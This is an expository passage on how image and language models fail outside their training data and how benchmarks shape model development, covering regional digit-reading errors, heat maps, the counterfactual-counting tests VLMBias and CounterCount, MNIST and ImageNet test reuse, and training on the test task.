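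The best-known story about a model failing in a new place is probably untrue. In the story, an army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, then discovered in later trials that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In other versions, the network learned the time of day or how the film had been developed. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no primary source. The story likely began when Edward Fredkin asked at a 1960s conference whether something like this might have happened. The X-ray cases are documented examples of the same problem.

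### Splitting the errors by group

Separate error rates for each group, like those in *Gender Shades*, mean little unless the groups are large enough. Wagstaff shows this difficulty in a test of whether digit readers treat parts of the United States differently.

Wagstaff generated 10,000 images of real five-digit postal codes (ZIP codes), each from digits written by one person. The best network, which misreads 0.83% of MNIST's test digits, misread at least one digit in 2.99% of the codes. If five digits each had an independent 0.83% chance of error, the figure would be

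$$1 - (1 - 0.0083)^5 = 4.1\%.$$

Wagstaff suggests that the lower figure comes partly from the mix of digits in postal codes. Who wrote the digits probably matters too. Half of MNIST's test digits come from students, whose writing is harder to read, but students are only about 14% of the people who supplied digits for the codes, based on Wagstaff's description of the selection.

About half of the network's mistakes produced an invalid code, which a sorting machine could catch. The other mistakes would send a letter to the wrong place. To see who would be affected, Wagstaff grouped the codes by region, using their first two digits, and compared the network with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier.

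| | Support vector machine | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits misread | 2.07% | 0.83% |
| Codes misread | 7.00% | 2.99% |
| Lowest regional error | 1% (Massachusetts) | 0% (Vermont) |
| Highest regional error | 13% (Puerto Rico) | 8% (Los Angeles) |

The high regional error rates are based on few codes, so they are imprecise. Two digits allow at most 100 regions, so the 10,000 codes in the test average about 100 per region. Puerto Rico's region is unlikely to have more, because the lowest code in the test is 00601. The region can therefore contain at most 399 of the 37,988 valid codes, or about 105 of the 10,000 tested. With 100 codes, an 8% error rate means eight misread codes, and the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 15%. For 13 misread codes, it runs from about 8% to 21%.

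Even these intervals overstate the evidence for regional bias, because each of the two regions is the worst of nearly a hundred. If there were a hundred regions with 100 codes each, and the network's true error were 2.99% in all of them, chance alone would give about one region eight or more mistakes and about five regions none. If the support vector machine's true error were 7% everywhere, about two of the hundred regions would reach 13% by chance. The real regions vary in size, and chance produces even more extreme rates in the small ones.

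The difference between the two models' overall errors passes this check easily, since it amounts to about 400 codes out of 10,000, but the regional pattern does not. Wagstaff also reports that in one region, covering parts of Colorado and Wyoming, the network's error was five points higher than the support vector machine's. This result is more interesting because it reverses the overall order, but the region had 100 codes, so the difference is five codes. That is too few to justify using different models in different places, which Wagstaff mentions as an option for the postal service.

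Some regional bias is still likely, because regions differ in their digits and some digits are harder to read. Suppose a model misreads 0.3% of zeros and 1.2% of nines. The first two digits would then add about 0.6 percentage points to the error rate for codes starting with 00, and about 2.4 points for codes starting with 99. One could estimate these digit error rates much more precisely than Wagstaff's regional rates, because the test contains 50,000 digits, with thousands of examples of most of them. Measuring each region's error rate directly to within one percentage point would take about 1,100 codes per region, assuming a rate of 3%. At the speed Wagstaff reports, a laptop could generate all the codes in a little over a day, though they would still reuse handwriting from the same people.

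MNIST divides more naturally, into digits written by Census workers and digits written by students. The test set has about 5,000 from each group, enough to measure an error rate of 1% to within roughly 0.3 percentage points if the digits were independent. Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction makes it possible to compare the two groups, but Wagstaff says it is still an open question which writers and which collection methods produced harder digits.

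### Looking at heat maps

A heat map marks the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer, so it can point to a cue that nobody thought to record. One method, SHAP, divides the image into patches, covers different combinations of them, and measures how the answer changes. Another, Grad-CAM, works backwards from the answer through the network's internal calculations.

The standard example of heat maps succeeding is from 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues used them to show that a classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag on many of the horse photographs in its training data. Erukude and colleagues describe a medical example, in which Majeed and colleagues trained networks to find COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The heat maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including printed text and areas outside the body. In both cases, the cue was in a specific part of the picture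 that could not contain valid evidence.

A heat map proves much less when the area it highlights is a sensible one. Zeng and colleagues made heat maps for a network that identifies which dataset an image came from, and the maps highlighted objects such as a herd of elephants, or a table and chair. The network may have used the content of the pictures, but traces of resizing are most visible where there are edges and texture, so a network that relied on those traces could also respond most strongly to the elephants. The maps show which parts of an image the network used, but not which properties of those parts. Similarly, a map that highlights the optic disc cannot show whether the glaucoma model reads the disc's structure or measures its size.

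Heat maps are also poor at showing cues that are spread over the whole image, such as the noise of a particular camera. And a map can look plausible even when the prediction is absurd. For the question about refried beans, Hill and colleagues' networks came with heat maps of the knee, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls spurious. A doctor who saw such a map next to a prediction of arthritis would have no reason to doubt it.

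People can interpret these explanations well when the cue is easy to name. In a 2016 experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, then showed people which parts of the pictures it used. Almost all of them worked out that it was detecting snow. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* notes that a later retelling described this deliberate flaw as an accident. The experiment supports using heat maps to look for objects in the wrong place, but it provides little evidence about cues that people have no word for, like the ones in the blank corners of the Yale portraits.

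A heat map is therefore most useful for deciding what to test next. If it highlights a copyright tag, the developer can paint over the tag and check whether the model still classifies the image as a horse.

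## Image-and-language models that answer from expectation

A developer can test a model by changing something that should not affect its answer, such as painting over the copyright tag on a picture of a horse. The opposite test is to change the part of the picture that should decide the answer and leave the rest alone. If the developer adds a fifth leg to a dog in a photograph, a model that counts legs will answer five, while a model that recognises the dog and returns the usual number will still answer four. Researchers call a picture a counterfactual image when it has been altered so that the usual answer is wrong.

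They use these images mainly to test image-and-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in words. Many such models join an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, to a language model trained on enormous amounts of web text. These models have no fixed list of labels, but they can still learn shortcuts. Nearly every dog on the web has four legs, so a model that recognises a dog can predict the number without counting, and networks tend to rely on the simpler of two cues. Filtering the web data differently would not help much, because filtering can't add pictures of dogs with five legs.

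### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues introduced a test called VLMBias in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025). For the animal pictures, they had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. They made four attempts per animal, inspected the results by hand, and kept one clear picture each of 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They similarly gave Adidas shoes a fourth stripe and Audi cars a fifth ring. They made flags, chessboards and other abstract pictures with code, which can add a stripe or remove a pawn exactly. The full set has 464 pictures, each in three sizes.

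The researchers tested five leading models of early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unaltered pictures, all five answered every question correctly. On the main test, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted.

| Task | Correct | Expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals | 2.1% | 94.1% |
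| Parts of shoe and car logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Pieces on a chessboard | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Marks in one cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The illusion questions raise the average. They have yes-or-no answers, and half of their pictures are unaltered, so a model that always gives the textbook answer scores 50%. The average accuracy on the other six tasks is 11.4%.

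People can easily see the extra legs if they have a moment to look. Vo and colleagues showed animal pictures to 78 volunteers for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. With two seconds, 94% of the answers about altered animals were right. With 0.2 seconds, only half were right and 34% were the usual number of legs, so people who get only a glimpse also fall back on expectation.

The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models recognised the subjects, but not that they counted anything, because the usual number was also the right one. Some of the altered pictures are also hard to count, such as a Go board, which has 19 lines in each direction, so a model could get them wrong simply by miscounting.

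### Small counts in matching pairs

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this difficulty by keeping the numbers small. It contains 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and one with an unusual number of some familiar part, such as a giraffe with five heads or a cottage with three chimneys. The team made both versions with an image generator, checked every pair by hand, and regenerated those that failed. The pairs cover 379 subjects, from insects to currency symbols.

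Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered multiple-choice questions with four options. Their average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones, compared with 64.6% for Gemma-4-31B, a model with downloadable weights. Ranking these two models by their accuracy on ordinary pictures would therefore give the wrong order for altered ones.

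People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these scores come from majority votes of 25 annotators per picture, which hide most individual mistakes. The annotators had also passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew what to expect. Individual people without this preparation would probably score somewhat lower. But the gap between people and models is too large for this to explain, and the volunteers in the VLMBias study did nearly as well without any voting.

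Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with reasoning switched off, so the models had to answer without first working through the problem in writing. The scores therefore don't measure the best these models can do.

### Expectation or poor counting

When a model answered wrongly about an altered picture, it gave the usual count 77% of the time. Each question offered the true count, the usual count and two other numbers, so a model choosing at random among the wrong options would pick the usual count in only a third of its errors. Poor counting alone would also produce a different pattern, because miscounts tend to land near the true number. If a parrot has four legs instead of two, a model that miscounts should often answer three or five. The usual count still made up about 74% of errors when the models had to supply a number themselves, so the multiple-choice format did not create the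 pattern.

Some errors must nevertheless come from miscounting, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how many. Suppose a model answers from expectation on a share $q$ of the altered pictures and counts on the rest, with accuracy $c$, and that its miscounts fall evenly on the three wrong options. The models were right on 49.5% of altered pictures and gave a wrong answer other than the usual count on 11.4%, so

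$$(1-q)\,c = 0.495, \qquad \tfrac{2}{3}(1-q)(1-c) = 0.114.$$

This gives $q \approx 0.33$ and $c \approx 0.74$. On these assumptions, the models answered from expectation on a third of the altered pictures and miscounted about a quarter of the rest. The estimate is rough. It implies 83% accuracy on ordinary pictures, but the measured accuracy was 91.6%, perhaps because expectation also helps when a model's count is uncertain.

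The models gave the usual count for about 65% of pictures with parts removed, such as a three-legged dog, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added, such as a cat with three tails. The errors on missing parts are better evidence that the models answer from expectation, because a smaller number should be easier to count.

Models also seem more likely to answer from expectation when the expectation is stronger. They gave the usual count for 73% of altered insects and other crawling creatures, but for only 9% of altered houses. A likely reason is that spiders always have eight legs, while the number of chimneys on a cottage varies.

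### Warnings, blurring and reasoning

If models answer from expectation, then weakening the expectation should help. Both studies tried several ways of doing this.

| Change | Study | Models | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that some images are altered | CounterCount | 16 | 4.3 |
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | CounterCount | 16 | 4.3 |
| Reasoning before answering | CounterCount | 4 | 3.8 |
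| Telling the model not to assume from prior knowledge | VLMBias | 5 | 1.9 |
| Asking the model to double-check | VLMBias | 5 | 2.7 |
| Removing the background | VLMBias | 5 | 21.1 |

CounterCount warned models that some pictures were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw, yet average accuracy reached only 53.8%. Blurring makes the subject harder to recognise, but a leg or feather that remains in focus can still reveal what it is.

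Vo and colleagues removed more of the context. They isolated the object of interest in each photograph from its background, and redrew the abstract pictures to look quite different from the familiar flag or board. The share of expected answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%, which is good evidence that recognising the scene had prompted many of them. Accuracy rose only to 38.1%, so the models also made many ordinary counting errors once the context was gone.

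The evidence on reasoning is limited. Alzahrani and colleagues tested reasoning in only four models, all with downloadable weights, and ran each once. In the VLMBias study, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models' reasoning got longer, then fell. The fall does not show that long reasoning reduces accuracy, since models may reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for them.

Locating each part before counting helps much more, if the model has learned to do it. Molmo-72B, which was trained to point at objects in pictures, counted the legs of altered animals correctly 90% of the time when it pointed at each leg. But it often answered without pointing, and its overall accuracy on these pictures was 49%. Telling the five leading models to locate each leg first raised their average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

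### Where the expectation comes from

The two studies disagree about the source of the expected answers. Vo and colleagues trace them to text that the language model was trained on before it was trained on any pictures. When they wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Putting the name in the question lowered the accuracy of the two models they tested by an average of 4.8 points.

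They also examined the internals of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. A simple classifier trained on its image encoder's output could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time, but the complete model answered "four" for over 99% of the five-legged ones. It therefore seems that the encoder captured the extra leg and the language model did not use that information. However, if only the five-legged animals had been edited, as in the main dataset, the classifier could have been detecting traces of the editing. The researchers repeated the test with plain rectangles drawn by code, and the classifier was right 99% of the time. The complete model was right only 66% of the time on these, although nobody has a fixed expectation about the number of rectangles in a picture.

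Alzahrani and colleagues did the reverse of adding names, replacing specific subjects in the questions with general terms, such as "parrot" with "animal". Neither accuracy nor the share of usual answers changed noticeably. They conclude that the expectation must come from the visual side, triggered when the model recognises the subject in the picture.

The two studies' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. A model that can recognise a parrot from a picture does not need the word "parrot", so hiding the name removes little information. Adding a name can still help a model recognise something less obvious. In the VLMBias test, naming the subject in the question lowered accuracy on chess pieces from 27% to 9% but made no difference for animals, where accuracy was already close to zero. Both sets of results are compatible with a model that recognises the subject from the picture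 and then recalls a number it learned from text. But the model could equally have learned the number from millions of photographs of two-legged parrots. To tell which, researchers would have to train models on datasets that differ only in whether the text mentions the number.

One of the VLMBias tasks needs neither source of expectation. It uses patterned grids in which the number of marks in each cell follows a rule the researchers invented, except in one cell. In 43% of cases, the models gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested for that cell, so a picture can itself create an expectation.

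The studies also differ on the effect of model size. Vo and colleagues compared two pairs of open models and found that the larger model in each pair gave the expected answer more often, which they attribute to its greater knowledge. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in most families of newer models, where the larger versions were more accurate on altered pictures and gave the usual count less often. Any link between a model's size and its reliance on expectation therefore depends on how developers train it.

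### Results for newer models

Scores on VLMBias have risen since the first tests. In a later run by Vo and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 30.7% overall, with 85% on the chess pieces but only 5% on the animals. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports November 2026 scores of 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna, 62.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 74.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Neither GPT-6 Luna nor Claude Haiku 5.5 is its maker's strongest model. These scores come from a sample of 128 VLMBias questions, so they are not directly comparable with the original 17.05%, and each has a margin of error of seven to nine points, but the improvement is too large to be explained by sampling alone.

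Zhang and colleagues also changed some of the weights of Qwen3.8-27B to make it take in finer detail and follow a counting procedure without being told to. Its score rose to 91.1%. The finer detail alone brought it to 78.4%, so most of the gain came with the procedure. They had developed these changes partly on other VLMBias questions, and the average gain on five unrelated tests was smaller, at 6.1 points.

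In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) went beyond counting and altered pictures of everyday objects, clothing and brain scans, among other things. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7% to 46.6%. The questions reminded the models of the usual fact before asking about the picture, so the results probably exaggerate the problem in normal use. An enlarged view of the relevant area raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, but most of the open models did no better with it, and some did worse.

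People often try out a new model on a single odd picture, which reveals very little. A model that is right on half of all altered pictures has a 50% chance of correctly counting the legs of a five-legged wolf, and one that is right on 90% has a 90% chance. Testing ten different pictures would be much more informative. The weaker model would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, and the stronger one about a third of the time.

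### Asking for an unusual picture

Image generators can also follow expectation instead of the prompt. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. This makes counterfactual images harder to produce and is one reason both teams had to check theirs by hand.

Measured evidence on image generators is sparse. In a small test reported in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), ChatGPT had three attempts at each picture and was told what was wrong after each failure. In November 2024, it could not produce a correct picture for 11 of the prompts. By July 2025, it did much better but still made mistakes.

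In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher describes asking each new image generator for a spider without its left front leg. Earlier generators kept drawing eight legs, and the latest removed the wrong leg. This is one person's experience with one request, but it suggests that a generator can depart from the usual number of legs and still not follow the instruction.

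### When the usual answer is the best guess

Relying on expectation is arguably sensible, because the usual answer is nearly always right. The digit classifier's 60% needed correcting for the same reason when sevens became rare. Suppose one dog picture in 1,000 shows five legs, a model counts correctly 95% of the time, and every time it miscounts a four-legged dog it gets five. A count of five is then correct less than 2% of the time, so the model should answer "four" even when it counts five.

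The argument depends on how reliable the count is. If the model mistook four legs for five only once in 10,000 pictures and never missed a fifth leg, about 91% of its counts of five would be correct, and it should rely on them. Counting a few large, clearly visible legs ought to be that reliable.

How much a model should rely on expectation also depends on how common altered pictures are. They make up half of CounterCount, so even a count that is 95% accurate would be right about 95% of the time when it reached five. The models had no way of knowing this at first, so their initial answers may have been reasonable guesses. But the warning told them that altered pictures were present, and their accuracy rose by only 4.3 points. A model that weighed its expectation against the evidence should have changed many more of its answers.

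A model that relies on expectation may express little doubt even when the picture looks odd. Vo and colleagues asked two models how confident they were in their VLMBias answers. The models' average confidence was 91%, but only 18% of the answers were correct.

People ask about a particular picture when the details of that case matter. They do not need a picture to find out how many legs dogs usually have, but an inspector needs one to check whether a machine is missing a bolt. A model that always reports the full number of bolts would never detect a missing one.

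## How benchmarks steer what gets built

Developers decide which designs to keep by comparing benchmark scores, so a public test set can shape models that never trained on it. Suppose a researcher tries a hundred settings of a network, each with a true error of 1%, and publishes the one that does best on MNIST's 10,000 test digits. If the settings made their mistakes independently, the measured errors would have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and the lowest would be about 0.75%, even though that setting is no better than the rest. Other researchers might still adopt it and try their own changes on the same digits.

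### The unreleased MNIST digits

MNIST's makers never released 50,000 of its test digits, so nobody could have tuned a model on them. Yadav and Bottou trained a range of methods on the usual training set, then tested them on the public test digits and on their copies of the unreleased ones.

| Method | Error on the public 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three networks combined | 0.24% | 0.32% |
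| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |

LeNet-5, a standard convolutional network from the 1990s, made about a third more errors on the recovered digits than on the public test digits. The copying process did not cause this, since the network's error on copies of the public digits was 0.81%. Reuse of the public test may explain only part of the gap, because the Census half of that test comes from 48 people, who may have been unusually neat. Nearest neighbours, which has only one number to tune, also did worse on the recovered digits, although chance could produce a difference of that size.

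The ranking of the ten methods in the paper's tables hardly changed. Two pairs of neighbours swapped places, and the methods in each pair had been only four digits apart on the public test.

Yadav and Bottou explain this stability with a paired comparison. Suppose classifier A misreads 200 of the 10,000 digits and classifier B misreads 170. Taken separately, their error rates are 2.0% and 1.7%, each with a margin of about 0.3 points, so the difference could be luck. But both classifiers read the same digits. If they share 160 of their errors, A alone misreads 40 digits and B alone misreads 10, and only these 50 digits help to decide which is better. If A and B were equally good, each of the 50 would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the difference would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7. The actual difference is 30. In general, A is worse with 95% confidence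 when

$$n_A - n_B \geq 1.7\sqrt{n_A + n_B},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the digits that only A or only B misreads.

With the usual correction for multiple comparisons, this conclusion would still hold if it were one of 4,545 such comparisons on the same test set. But the margin on A's own error rate grows to about 0.5 points after only 50 experiments. The correction assumes that researchers plan all their comparisons in advance. In practice they choose each experiment after seeing the last, so the real limits are lower.

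### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

ImageNet has no hidden reserve of test pictures, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made a new test by repeating the original procedure. They took candidates from the photo site Flickr, with similar search terms and upload dates, and hired Mechanical Turk workers to confirm the labels. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the 10,000 new pictures. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much earlier network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. A straight line describes the results well:

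$$a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2,$$

with both accuracies in per cent.

The slope of 1.11 means that the newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. If years of tuning on the old test had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues therefore thought that tuning was an unlikely explanation, although they could not rule out a loss that was the same for every model. They suspected that the new pictures were harder.

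The choice of pictures also affected scores. Models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original test when the new test used the pictures that the largest share of workers had accepted, and 3.2 points lower when it used pictures that at least 70% of workers had accepted. The 11.8-point average drop came from the version meant to match the original acceptance rates. All three versions used correctly labelled pictures from the same pool.

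In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) identified a statistical flaw in that attempt at matching. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so the measured acceptance rates were noisy. In a hypothetical example, 90% of all workers would accept a clear picture and 60% would accept a doubtful one. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their pictures, so the example assumes that 800 of 1,000 original pictures are clear, but only 200 of 1,000 new candidates are. The flaw can be seen among the pictures that exactly eight of ten workers accepted.

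| Source | Clear pictures with 8 of 10 votes | Doubtful pictures with 8 of 10 votes | Share of all workers who would accept them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original pictures | 155 | 24 | 86% |
| 1,000 new candidates | 39 | 97 | 69% |

Both groups of pictures have a measured acceptance rate of 80%, but most of the new pictures in the match are doubtful ones that scored high by chance. Rechecking the same ten votes would not reveal this. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes on each picture and found average acceptance rates of 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. The earlier votes had put the new pictures slightly ahead.

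After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. The new test's makers had accidentally made it harder, which explained most of what had looked like a failure to cope with nearly identical data. Reuse and other differences between the old and new pictures could account for some of the remainder.

### Why rankings are useful

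Stable rankings are the best argument for benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes how DARPA, the American defence research agency, adopted shared tests in the late 1980s, after researchers had repeatedly promised more than they delivered. DARPA gave everyone the same training data for a given problem and measured performance on data the researchers had not seen. Scientists now use the method too. The protein-structure models that earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a Nobel Prize in 2024 had substantially outperformed all earlier methods in a long-running contest of this kind.

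*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but points out that model rankings often carry over to very different data. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures, to be as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets.

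This is good evidence about methods, because the researchers retrained every network on the new data. A hospital that trains the best ImageNet design on its own X-rays has some reason to expect it to beat older designs. But a network that someone else has already trained may have learned another hospital's markers, so the evidence gives the hospital no such reason to trust it. The hospital also can't tell from a ranking whether even the best model is accurate enough.

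The argument is weaker for language models. Developers train them on different data, so a model can rank higher because its training data resembled the test. Many rankings also combine scores from dozens of tasks, and according to the institute's essay, adding a few weak models to such a comparison can change the order at the top.

### Datasets in MNIST's format

Researchers also copy the format of successful benchmarks. *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) attributes MNIST's popularity partly to convenience, since the files are small, free and easy to read in any programming language. A new dataset in the same format works with existing programs. In 2017 the online retailer Zalando released Fashion-MNIST, which replaces the ten digits with ten kinds of clothing but keeps the number and size of the images.

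EMNIST adds the letters from the NIST forms and many more of the digits, for a total of 814,255 characters. Cohen and colleagues knew that NIST had recommended using the students' writing as a separate, harder test, and saw some merit in that. But they followed MNIST's example, combining the students' writing with the Census workers' and drawing new training and test sets at random. This again removed the test on a different population. If the draw ignored who wrote each character, as their description suggests, then most people's writing is in both sets, whereas MNIST kept the writers in its training and test sets separate.

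*BHDD* (Aung, Htet and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of handwritten Burmese digits collected from more than 150 people. About 120 of them were assigned to the training set and the rest to the test set, so no writer appeared in both. A network trained on the set correctly classified 99.83% of the 27,561 test digits. Contributors filled each page with 500 to 600 copies of a single digit, which may make their writing more regular than it would be in a phone number or a price.

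The team then photographed most of the pages with phones and extracted the digits with a program. About 2,500 pages at that density would hold well over a million digits, but the finished dataset has only 87,561. Some of the difference arose because the team evened out the training classes, and some because the program recovered few digits from many photographs. Contributors could retake a picture until the extracted digits looked clean, and reviewers later removed illegible ones. The 99.83% therefore applies to digits filtered for neatness at several stages, much as NIST's older cutting program had filtered the Census digits.

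The large test set also provides less information than its size suggests. Each of the roughly 30 test writers supplied about 900 digits. At the correlation of 0.01 used earlier for MNIST's writers, the 27,561 digits would provide only as much information as about 2,700 independent ones. The classes are also uneven, with 6,856 zeros but 389 nines, so a model could misread every nine and still score 98.6%.

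Wu, Yang and Prabhu (2020) made *Afro-MNIST*, a set of teaching datasets in the MNIST format for four African scripts, including Ge'ez, which people use to write Amharic and Tigrinya. They collected no handwriting. For each numeral, they took one printed character from a computer font and had a program bend and corrupt it in thousands of random ways. LeNet-5 scored 99.92% on the synthetic Ge'ez test images, higher than its 99.65% on MNIST.

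The same network scored 30.30% on a small set of handwritten Ge'ez numerals, where guessing would score about 10%. The synthetic test had only measured whether it could recognise one font after a known kind of distortion. People write some of the numerals quite differently from the printed characters, and distorting the printed forms does not produce the handwritten ones. Differences in image preparation may also have contributed to the low score, as they did with Mehlig's tablet digits. Wu and colleagues reported the score themselves and suggested using a few handwritten examples as starting points where they exist.

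### Choosing data for a score

Developers of large models also use benchmarks to decide what to train on. They filter a web collection in several ways, train a model on each version and keep the filter that gives the best scores. Their choice of filter therefore depends on what the benchmark contains. The pictures in ImageNet, for example, come mostly from a few Western countries.

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a popular filter that keeps only pictures with English captions. They trained CLIP-like models on 10 billion image-text pairs each. Some models were trained on the filtered data, and others on pictures from the whole web with all captions translated into English, so that mainly the pictures differed.

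| Test | English captions only | Whole web, translated | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% | −2.1 |
| Finding the right caption (COCO) | 59.3% | 54.0% | −5.3 |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% | +5.6 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 50.0% | +1.4 |
| Everyday objects from six regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.8% | +1.0 |

A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO, as many do, would keep the English-only filter. The resulting model is more likely to mistake the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. It also does worse on objects in poor homes. On Dollar Street, it correctly identified 29.9% of objects in the poorest group of homes and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. Training on the whole web cut the gap to 27.4 points, so most of the gap has causes other than the filter.

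The trade-off was partly avoidable. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on the whole web first and then briefly on English captions. It matched or beat the English-only model on the Western tests and still did better on the other tests. A developer who had already chosen the filter for its ImageNet score would have had little reason to try this.

This can happen without anyone deliberately choosing English. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) notes that a filtering model biased towards English discards a disproportionate share of captions in other languages.

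Developers can filter training text to match a benchmark. The method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) scores web documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions. Comparing every document with every question would take too long, so the method trains a small classifier to predict which documents would rank in the top tenth. The developer then keeps the best-scoring 10% of the text. This is a sensible way to build a model for tasks like those in the benchmark, but a higher score on the same benchmark is then weak evidence that the model has improved at anything else.

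### Practising for the test

Developers check their training data for test questions, which may be included by accident or to cheat. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact copies, near-duplicates and questions with the same meaning. Checking for meaning matters because a search for matching text can miss a paraphrased question, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes.

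Practising on the same type of question is allowed, and it can change the rankings too. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 language models on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They described a model's accuracy $A$ as

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N + r,$$

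plus random noise. Here $C$ is the amount of computation used in the main training, $c$ is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions.

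Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, older models given the extra training led the other older models by 8.6 and 22.3 points, much like the newer models' leads. The second used ARC and HellaSwag, two tests that score a model by the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Newer models had no significant lead on these tests until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice, which produced a lead similar to the one on MMLU. Memorised MMLU questions would not explain a lead on other tests that depends on the format.

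The newer models' gains still benefit someone who wants a model to solve school mathematics problems, and training on 600,000 of them may teach some mathematics as well as the format. Comparing models after equal training on such problems is fairer for a developer choosing one to train further, while the original score is closer to the performance someone will get from using the model as it is.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends giving models equal practice as a standard part of testing, because it makes the rankings from different benchmarks agree better. Suitable practice material is hard to find. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026), accuracy on one mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the practice set used.

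Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with its answer, which teaches the model the format. The model then answers each test question many times without seeing the answer key, and training rewards the answers that match the majority. In published results, versions of one mathematics model with extra reasoning training led the original by 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel applied their method to all of them, the average lead almost vanished. A version trained on the output of a stronger model kept an advantage, so the method does not erase every difference. But rewarding majority answers may also improve a model's reasoning, in which case familiarity with the task would explain less of the 27-point lead than Wang and Heckel suggest.

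A low benchmark score can reflect unfamiliarity with the test's format rather than a lack of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, and the model did worse on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. The score might have dropped only because the filter had removed multiple-choice questions, so the researchers trained the filtered and unfiltered models on the same 98,764 multiple-choice documents. The filtered model still did much worse, which suggests that it lacked the knowledge.

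All these experiments require access to a model's weights, so they say little directly about the leading commercial systems.

### The $50,000 line in fairness research

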